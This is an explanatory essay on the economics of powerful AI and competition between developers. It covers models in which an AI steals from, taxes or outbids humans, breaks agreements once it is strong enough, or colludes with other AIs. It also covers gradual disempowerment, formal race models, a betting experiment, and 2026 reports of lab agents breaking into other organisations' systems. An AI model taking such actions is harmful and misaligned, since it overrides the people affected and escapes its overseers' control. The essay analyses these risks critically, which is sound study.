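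In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to steal. People could refuse to produce more than they need to live on, leaving almost nothing to take. The AI might then pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the zinc would be worth 4 to the AI on delivery, and it could get 3 by doing something else without people. It will pay for the zinc if it discounts the delivery by no more than a quarter.

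Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would happen only if people could neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI was impatient. But some of the other outcomes are also bad. He accepts that his argument about taxes also describes slavery, in which an owner might provide food, healthcare and education because healthy slaves produce more. People treated this way would survive and receive a share of resources, but they would not govern themselves.

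### If people have nothing worth buying

Thompson's AI spares people because it earns more in the long run from taxing them than from ruining them. This assumes that it can't replace them with something more productive. Suppose that after stealing everything, the AI could build machines on the same land and earn 40 a year instead of 10. That is more than the 30 it gets from the tax, so it would steal however patient it was. A more patient AI would have even more reason to steal, because it would care more about the extra income in later years.

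Thompson answers with comparative advantage, but Yudkowsky's hotdog example showed that this doesn't protect workers whom the AI can replace. Salib and Goldstein take this problem more seriously and say that the result depends on which resource the AI is short of.

An AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible might hire people to maintain its servers if it has plenty of energy but few computer chips. That would save its chips for mathematics, and it could pay people in energy, which they need for food and warmth. If it is short of energy, feeding people uses energy it wants for itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

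They suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. But the AI could also use the spare energy to make more chips, and would then need human workers less. People seem more likely to be useful during a period of rapid construction than forever.

Hanson has a better reply, because his pensioners live on land, shares and other property they already own and don't need anyone to hire them. Salib and Goldstein agree that people could sell resources to AIs for a while, but think this protection would end once the AIs had bought what they wanted. People could instead keep shares in the AI economy and live on the returns, but they would then depend entirely on the law that protects those shares.

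Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, perhaps through pollution. He suggests paying it to stop. That could work if people had something valuable to offer, but not if the AI were self-sufficient.

### If the AIs leave people outside the law

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. Hanson's reply depends on AIs using the same law among themselves as they use with people. An AI that took human property would then weaken a rule that protected its own property.

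Salib and Goldstein mention a historical case that supports both sides. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the property of merchants whom it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants lost the money they had lent to its victims and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders in general. Robbing one group harmed the trade of the others, but this didn't stop the Inquisition. AIs that robbed humans might limit this damage better, because they could easily tell humans from AIs and make it clear that only humans were at risk.

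Some evidence suggests that trade makes groups less willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded for centuries. They also cite an experiment in which giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the people studied could not copy themselves or easily replace the other group's workers.

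Competition between AIs would protect people more if the AIs couldn't coordinate. In Thompson's account, people can escape a greedy AI only if its rivals will take them, and he accepts that collusion would leave them trapped. Salib and Goldstein think identical copies of one system might act as a single decision-maker, so they would deny AIs any general right to copy themselves. They would also deny AIs full privacy, so that people could see how powerful the AIs were becoming. These limits seem sensible while governments can enforce them. Once governments can't, people would be protected only if the AIs chose to include them in their agreements.

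### If people lose their bargaining power

Bargains also depend on how strong each side is, and an AI could grow stronger very quickly. If it has a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of all resources, it can expect to get about 98% of them by fighting, so it would accept only a settlement that left people with less than 2%. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of the Earth's land, and they would need it before the AI had spread into space.

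This makes trust difficult, contrary to what Barnett expects. An AI that signs a fair agreement this year may be able to break it safely in ten years, and people know that. Thucydides gave a similar explanation for the war between Athens and Sparta, which he thought became inevitable because Sparta feared Athens' growing power.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade keeps the peace in their model only if the two sides don't know when the trade will end. If both knew that the AI could win easily in year ten, people would do better to attack in year nine. The AI would foresee this and attack in year eight, and so on back to the present. Nobody would actually know the date, which helps, but a constant risk that trade will end makes future gains from it count for less, just as impatience does. On Salib and Goldstein's numbers, people trading daily with the AI would do better to attack first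 if they saw more than about a 20% chance each year that it would overpower them.

Salib and Goldstein think that trade would remain worthwhile for an AI until it was extremely powerful. For attacking to be the better option, it would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked too quickly for people to burn their own crops in revenge. People could also set up an automatic system to destroy valuable resources if an AI took over. The law could give an AI rights on the condition that it not use its wealth to arm itself. An AI with property and plans of its own would have something to lose, so fines and other punishments could deter it.

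They accept that an AI might keep the peace, grow rich and attack once it was sure to win. But they argue that giving AIs rights would probably still reduce the danger overall, since a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack almost at once. That prediction of an early attack follows from the payoffs they chose. If people could keep such an AI under control without giving it rights, the rights would mainly help it become dangerous.

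### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose their bargaining power without anyone attacking them or breaking the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without them. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if its money came from taxes on AI profits instead.

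For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending now makes up around 70% of the economy. Firms therefore produce mostly for people who earn their money by working. If AIs did the work, that money would go to whoever owned the AIs, which in some cases might effectively be the AIs themselves. Firms would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

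Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version in which people become richer but lose influence. They might live well on investments or a basic income while most of the economy came to serve AI projects that meant nothing to them. In the severe version, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. Property rights could remain intact throughout, so the law Hanson relies on would not prevent either outcome unless people owned enough to live on.

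People might notice and pass laws to protect themselves. But companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and the resulting policies could make the companies even richer.

Salib and Goldstein give a reason to doubt that human work will lose its value so completely. As farming and manufacturing became more efficient, their share of the economy shrank, while the share of sectors that still depended on people grew. The same could happen with AI if some valuable work still needs people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still better at some important jobs, employers and governments would continue to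 need them.

A faster race would make gradual disempowerment harder to prevent. Suppose half the economy belongs to firms that leave most decisions to AI and grow by 20% a year, and the other half to firms that keep people in charge and grow by 10%. After five years, the first group would have 61% of the economy, or 77% if faster AI progress raised that group's growth to 40% a year. A legislature that took five years to agree on new rules would then face a much larger industry with more money to oppose them.

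This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. An owner who wants to keep human staff may have to replace them because a competitor already has, and one who wants to check the AI's decisions may find that checking takes too long. Competing governments could face the same pressure. Safety work that makes an AI more obedient wouldn't remove that pressure, and could add to it by making owners more willing to hand over important work.

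Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will soon make those skills useless. Few people will spend ten years learning a profession they expect to disappear in five. The faster AI seems to be advancing, the sooner people will stop training, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. A country that later wanted to put people back in charge might have too few who knew how to do the work.

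## How competition changes safety effort: two models and an experiment

Whether rivals in a race to superintelligence would cut their safety effort to stay ahead depends on how close they are, how much each would mind losing, what they know about one another and how much of the danger each one bears. People who fear such a race usually assume they would. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out the effect of each factor. In 2026 two researchers published an experiment in which several hundred people played a small version of the race for money.

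### The leader can only be as careful as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's $s$, and otherwise causes a disaster.

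A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe success at 1, and a rival's safe success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and let $\Delta$ be the leader's lead over the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by going slightly below $s-\Delta$. Its own AI would then succeed with a probability of about $s-\Delta$, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability $s$, which the runner-up values at $s(1-e)$. It will therefore overtake if

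$$s-\Delta>s(1-e),\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader would lose the race if its safety level went above $\Delta/e$, and going lower would only make its own AI more dangerous. It therefore sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader's capability matters only through its effect on the lead. At full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.8 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions, while a weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a rival at 0.1 takes four-tenths.

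If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the capabilities of $n$ teams divide that range into $n+1$ pieces with the same average length. The leader's lead over the second team is one of those pieces, so it averages $1/(n+1)$. At full enmity, the leader's average safety level equals this average lead, which is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The probability of disaster is then 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five.

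### What enmity, numbers and information do

Full enmity is an extreme assumption, because few people would be indifferent between a rival company building a safe superintelligence and a disaster that might kill them too. With an enmity of 0.1, the same formula gives a disaster probability of about 10% with two teams and 22% with five. The danger also falls if skill matters more than cutting corners. When all capabilities are known, making the range of capabilities ten times wider has the same effect as dividing enmity by ten.

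Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. In the second case, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon$, which is worth $\varepsilon se$. But it makes a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at $s=1/(en)$, so teams choose that level, or full safety if that number is above 1.

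Putting numbers into the formulas for all three cases gives the winner's average safety level:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 17% | 44% | 28% |
| Everyone's capability | 33% | 17% | 58% | 33% |

The race is safest throughout when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to drop its precautions, since that is its best chance of winning, and a leader that learns it has a close rival has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

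But at an enmity of 0.5, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. A leader that knows it is more than 0.5 ahead in capability takes every precaution. When two teams know only their own capabilities, even the most capable team possible takes only two-thirds of the precautions, because it can't rule out a close rival.

Extra teams can also make the race safer, though only in unusual conditions. In one such case, enmity is 0.5, each team knows only its own capability, and capabilities range from 0 to 5, so skill matters far more than haste. The chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

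In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation, since teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers probably know much more about where they stand, because companies now release their models and publish test results. Developers could still reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, as the researchers suggest. Secrecy might help in some conditions, but the researchers warn that it could also make trust and agreements harder.

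The model leaves out a great deal, including any chance for teams to change their safety levels later or learn by waiting. But it shows that a race can be very dangerous even if no team is careless or mistaken about the risk. Each team knows exactly how likely its AI is to fail, and takes that risk because it would otherwise lose.

### A prize and a shared danger

Real development takes time, which developers can use to learn how to make their systems safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this for competing companies, or labs. The race in the model covers a takeoff period, which starts when an AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

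Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capable systems are more dangerous while in use, and training a new one adds to the danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. On Gan's figures, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

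A lab that slows down therefore knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also runs a dangerous system for longer at that stage. If the lab learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add to the danger, and in Gan's calculations even labs acting together would not slow down.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. But each lab has two reasons to go faster than would be best for the group. Speed improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and it ignores the danger its haste creates for its rivals.

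We can work out how much these reasons matter by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Let $V$ be the amount by which a month's delay at every lab would reduce the total hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole takeoff period. One of $N$ labs acting alone reduces it by only $V/N$. The delay costs that lab $r$, because it values later rewards less, and it also makes the lab less likely to win the prize. The lab accepts the delay if

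$$\frac{V}{N}\ge r+\frac{\kappa\pi(N-1)}{N},\qquad\text{or}\qquad V\ge Nr+\kappa\pi(N-1).$$

$\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half the total and a $\kappa$ of 0.075. At that $\kappa$, a lab a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. With these values, the right-hand side is about 8.3% a month.

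A common rule that sets one limit on speed for every lab changes both sides of this calculation. No lab falls behind when all of them slow down together, and the group counts all of the danger it creates. The group accepts another month of delay whenever $V$ is at least $r$, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much extra safety to accept a month's delay.

| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
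|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect who won the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule in this table is the one that would be best for the labs themselves, and it gives no weight to the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone else. So even labs that cared only about their own rewards would choose to take almost four times as long if they could all be bound to the same rule. They would use almost none of their computing power for research at first. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by month 69 it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of it is more than a lab's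 entire supply at the start.

Most of the reduction in risk comes from a very long delay. A rule that allowed only 12 months of delay would achieve about 40% of that reduction, leaving the risk at nearly 50%.

The prize and the shared danger also make each other worse, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if speed didn't affect who won the prize, and to 33% if labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research created. The prize accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. Gan averages the two to get 65%.

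### More safety effort without a slower race

A government might require more safety effort without limiting speed. In Gan's model, if every racing lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4.1%.

One reason for the difference is that labs race harder when the technology is safer. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by using 61% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, which would raise the chance to 66% and cancel about a quarter of the improvement.

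The 53.6% figure should be treated with some caution because in that case the racing labs spend the other 75% of their computing power on research and leave none for customers, which no real company could keep up for long. They do so because the model leaves out customer revenue. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race about as fast as before.

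One careful lab also achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. If it cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

Gan finds one way to slow the race without limiting research directly. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry equally. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs would publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

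### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumed that a race would take 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose $\kappa$ so that they would. His model estimates how much slower and safer development would be under a common rule if these assumptions are true, but it isn't evidence that they are.

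Even that depends on how much researchers can learn about safety by waiting. Gan set that amount so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

He repeated the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race. The common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8%, which is still a large drop, but of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab wants about seven times as much extra safety in return for a month's delay as the group would, down from 33 times. On average, the prize explains only 44% of the gap, so the shared danger becomes the bigger cause.

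Below a risk of about 11.8%, no value of $\kappa$ makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. They would go faster than that even without a prize for speed, because they are impatient and bear only a third of the danger they cause. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks below this threshold, at 5% to 10%, although those figures aren't specifically about a full-speed race. The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because a short takeoff makes each extra month with a dangerous system more harmful. Stretching the takeoff to 36 months changes little, and a common rule then gives a 4% chance of catastrophe.

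Gan names several other limits. Labs choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they can't react to a rival that pulls ahead. He sets the level of safety effort himself rather than having the model determine it, and he mostly compares identical labs. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, and more of it doesn't speed up safety research. He also assumes the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

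The direction of his result is easier to trust than its size. If delay makes AI safer, and if each lab gains from being first but bears only part of the danger, labs acting alone will go faster than they would if they chose a pace together. But nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether a common rule would save two people in three or one in five.

### When rivals can respond to each other

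In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. They find that selfish firms can sometimes hold back without government intervention.

In the model, a safety threshold rises at a constant rate $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate $\alpha$, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate $\beta$. The firms can race or practise pacing, which means advancing together as fast as the threshold rises.

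When the hazard above the threshold is constant, firms race if it is lower than $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the amount by which racing together makes profits grow faster than pacing, because the extra growth outweighs the danger. If the hazard is higher, pacing can last. A firm whose rival always races gains $(1-g)\alpha$ in growth by racing too, so slowing down is worthwhile for it only if the hazard exceeds that amount.

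With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and a threshold that rises at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both firms would be better off pacing, but racing and pacing can each sustain themselves. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Greater danger therefore helps, because it gives each firm a stronger selfish reason to stop racing.

This is encouraging only if firms judge the danger correctly. A firm that thinks the hazard is 0.3 when it is really 1.5 will race when it should hold back. Firms may also start too far above the threshold. Waiting for safety to catch up would then take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing, even if it would have paced from a safer starting point.

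Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm keeps its newest systems to itself for a while before releasing them, it can build a lead before its rival finds out and responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing works only if this delay is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it can help. The results differ because competitors can do different things with the information in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-step race, a team that learns it has a close competitor can only respond by cutting its own safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can agree, at least tacitly, to go slowly, and information helps them notice cheating so that they can punish it by racing afterwards.

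*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

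When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI is no longer worth the risk to them. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago Harris School article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Below that threshold, giving each firm more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms.

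These three economists are more hopeful than Gan about one firm acting alone, because they expect rivals to slow down if that firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model, when one of several equal labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to gain, but speed up if it is small. A firm that hopes to lead by example would therefore need to know how large the prize is for its rivals by that measure.

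### A race played for money

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when facing a similar choice. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds volunteers for studies, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

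Each participant played a company racing against one other person. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned slightly more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

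The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others, and the researchers later added a third group with a maximum of 10%.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but people chose unsafe development about equally often, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by asking them to pick one of six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe, but it didn't.

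The first failure is less surprising once we calculate the payoff from a single unsafe choice. In a nine-round race between two people who always play safe, each ends up with 59 units. If one of them plays unsafe just once, that person finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round in nine means only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected reward is about 99 units. With a maximum risk of 60%, the expected reward is about 103 units. The incentive to edge ahead is therefore nearly the same at both risk levels. But if both people respond by playing unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 units at the 90% level.

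People in the 10% group chose unsafe development more often (64.0%). But the researchers ran that group later, and its members differed in other ways. For example, about 69% came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### How people reacted to their rivals

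After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in people's choices from the second round on. The clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among people who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The effect was weaker in the analysis preregistered to test attitudes to risk, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Such differences between pairs could make players seem to copy each other. In this analysis, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.057$).

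The researchers put falling behind in their title, but their evidence that it led to unsafe play is less secure. When both players had just played safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose unsafe next. This was barely significant ($p=0.048$) when the analysis included each person's first choice of the game, and not significant ($p=0.113$) when it didn't. Among people who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. Fear of falling behind may well have influenced some choices, but the data don't show that it drove unsafe play in general.

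Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model in which players either always played safe, always played unsafe, or started with a safe or unsafe move and then copied their rival's last move. The model reproduced the general pattern across the three groups. They chose these strategies after seeing how people had behaved, so the model is a reasonable description of the results but not an independent test.

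For real laboratories, the experiment suggests only that some people who start out careful may become less careful after a rival takes a risk. Its figures are a poor basis for predicting what a company would do, because the participants were individuals playing for a £2 prize. A laboratory has a board, investors, regulators and staff who may object, and it could lose far more.

The experiment also omits the main danger in the race models, an AI disaster that could harm every developer and everybody else. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the winner. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin a stranger, or less careful if they thought the stranger would probably ruin them anyway. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the unsafe play was caused by competition. Someone working alone might also have taken risks to move faster. To measure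 the effect of competition, researchers would need to give some people the same choices without a rival.

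## What competing developers have done, and whether they can agree to slow down

In 2025 and 2026, developers behaved in some respects much as the race models predict, but two leading companies also held back at times when a rival might have gained on them.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated its policy on the safeguards that dangerous systems need. A new clause lets the company adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

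Anthropic, the maker of Claude, changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the policy as extra safeguards that Anthropic must add as its models reach certain levels of capability and risk. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

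That is very close to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. OpenAI's clause is more like what some players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where they took a risk after their rival had just taken one.

Both policies are good evidence that competition limits how much caution these companies will promise. They are weaker evidence that it has reduced the caution they actually take, because OpenAI may never use its clause and Anthropic might not have kept its old pledge.

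Accidents give a better idea of how careful companies are in practice. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic found three such break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google didn't disclose attacks from May until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. Four companies made similar mistakes within a few months, so the standard of care across the industry is probably low. But competition may not be the reason. Every leading developer has rivals, so there is no company free of competitive pressure to compare them with.

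### Pauses, a shelved model and a delay

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so that staff could work on safety and security. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of the month after its researchers raised safety concerns.

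Outsiders can see that OpenAI didn't release the model, but they have to rely on its account of what else stopped and what its staff did with the time.

These decisions may also have been good business. A company whose AI breaks into other people's systems can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back once the danger to their own profits is high enough, and OpenAI's pauses fit that pattern well. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would treat a danger that fell mostly on other people.

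Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would begin pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, in January instead of November. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, no particular incident prompted the decision. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

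Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that size. But METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic could do nothing for six weeks and still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it once made in 92. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic is in fact continuing smaller-scale research during the delay.

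Only Anthropic knows when the training would otherwise have begun, so outsiders can't easily tell how much time it gave up for safety. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a one-day rise can have many causes.

Amodei thinks caution can spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. This is his own account, but one recent case supports it. In September he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same.

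The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both promises but says that neither company has fully kept its promise, because each has trade secrets to protect. He also points out that a company must stay near the front to influence others this way, and that staying there pushes them to go faster. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says only that Anthropic has tried to manage the tension and has made mistakes.

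Companies do sometimes slow down alone, for weeks at a time. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a shared rule, so it matters whether developers should slow down together and whether they can.

### The case for staying ahead

Some people think that a careful country should try to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view before arguing against it. The view assumes that AGI is possible soon, that some rival is racing to build it or soon will be, and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough technological lead to dominate the world. It also assumes that a rival with that advantage would be a grave threat. For example, an authoritarian government might use AGI to abolish free elections and control its population permanently. In 2024, a commission advising the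 US Congress took the threat seriously enough to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

Other arguments also support the view. If AGI could cure diseases, people who are ill now have reason to want it quickly, and Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems, to study them and to have them do some of the research. And if AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

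A similar argument applies to companies. Amodei says that how dangerous AI is depends heavily on the choices of whoever builds it, and that well-built systems will be among the best defences against badly built ones. If other companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, it seems better for a careful one to lead. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

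Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the contest between two countries with payoffs, which they then revise twice:

| What happens | Payoff as supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race and your rival doesn't | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Your rival races and you don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

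The original payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model, so both countries race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced.

Misaligned AI is only one of several dangers behind the reduction from 2 to 1. A winner with a perfectly obedient AI could still use it to tyrannise people. A country that feared losing might start a war to stop its rival from finishing. Competition could also push people to hand more and more decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Laws and treaties could reduce these dangers, but governments can't write them much faster just because AI is advancing faster.

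A race would weaken safety research too. Many researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and their results are useful only if a developer is willing to stop when a test goes badly. Faster development also leaves less time to learn from each generation of systems. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work before a more advanced one replaces it.

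The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A country might be one generation of AI ahead of its rival but need to be fifteen ahead. Its rival could also steal the finished system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

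They conclude that racing is no longer clearly the better choice, but their last column supports this less than it may seem to. If your rival holds back, you get 3 whether you race or not. If your rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So unless your choice affects your rival's, racing is never worse and sometimes better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, because a country that sees its rival racing has more reason to race itself. Let $p$ be the chance that your rival holds back if you do, and $q$ the chance that it holds back if you race. With the payoffs in the last column, holding back is better when

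$$3p>3q+(1-q),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1+2q}{3}.$$

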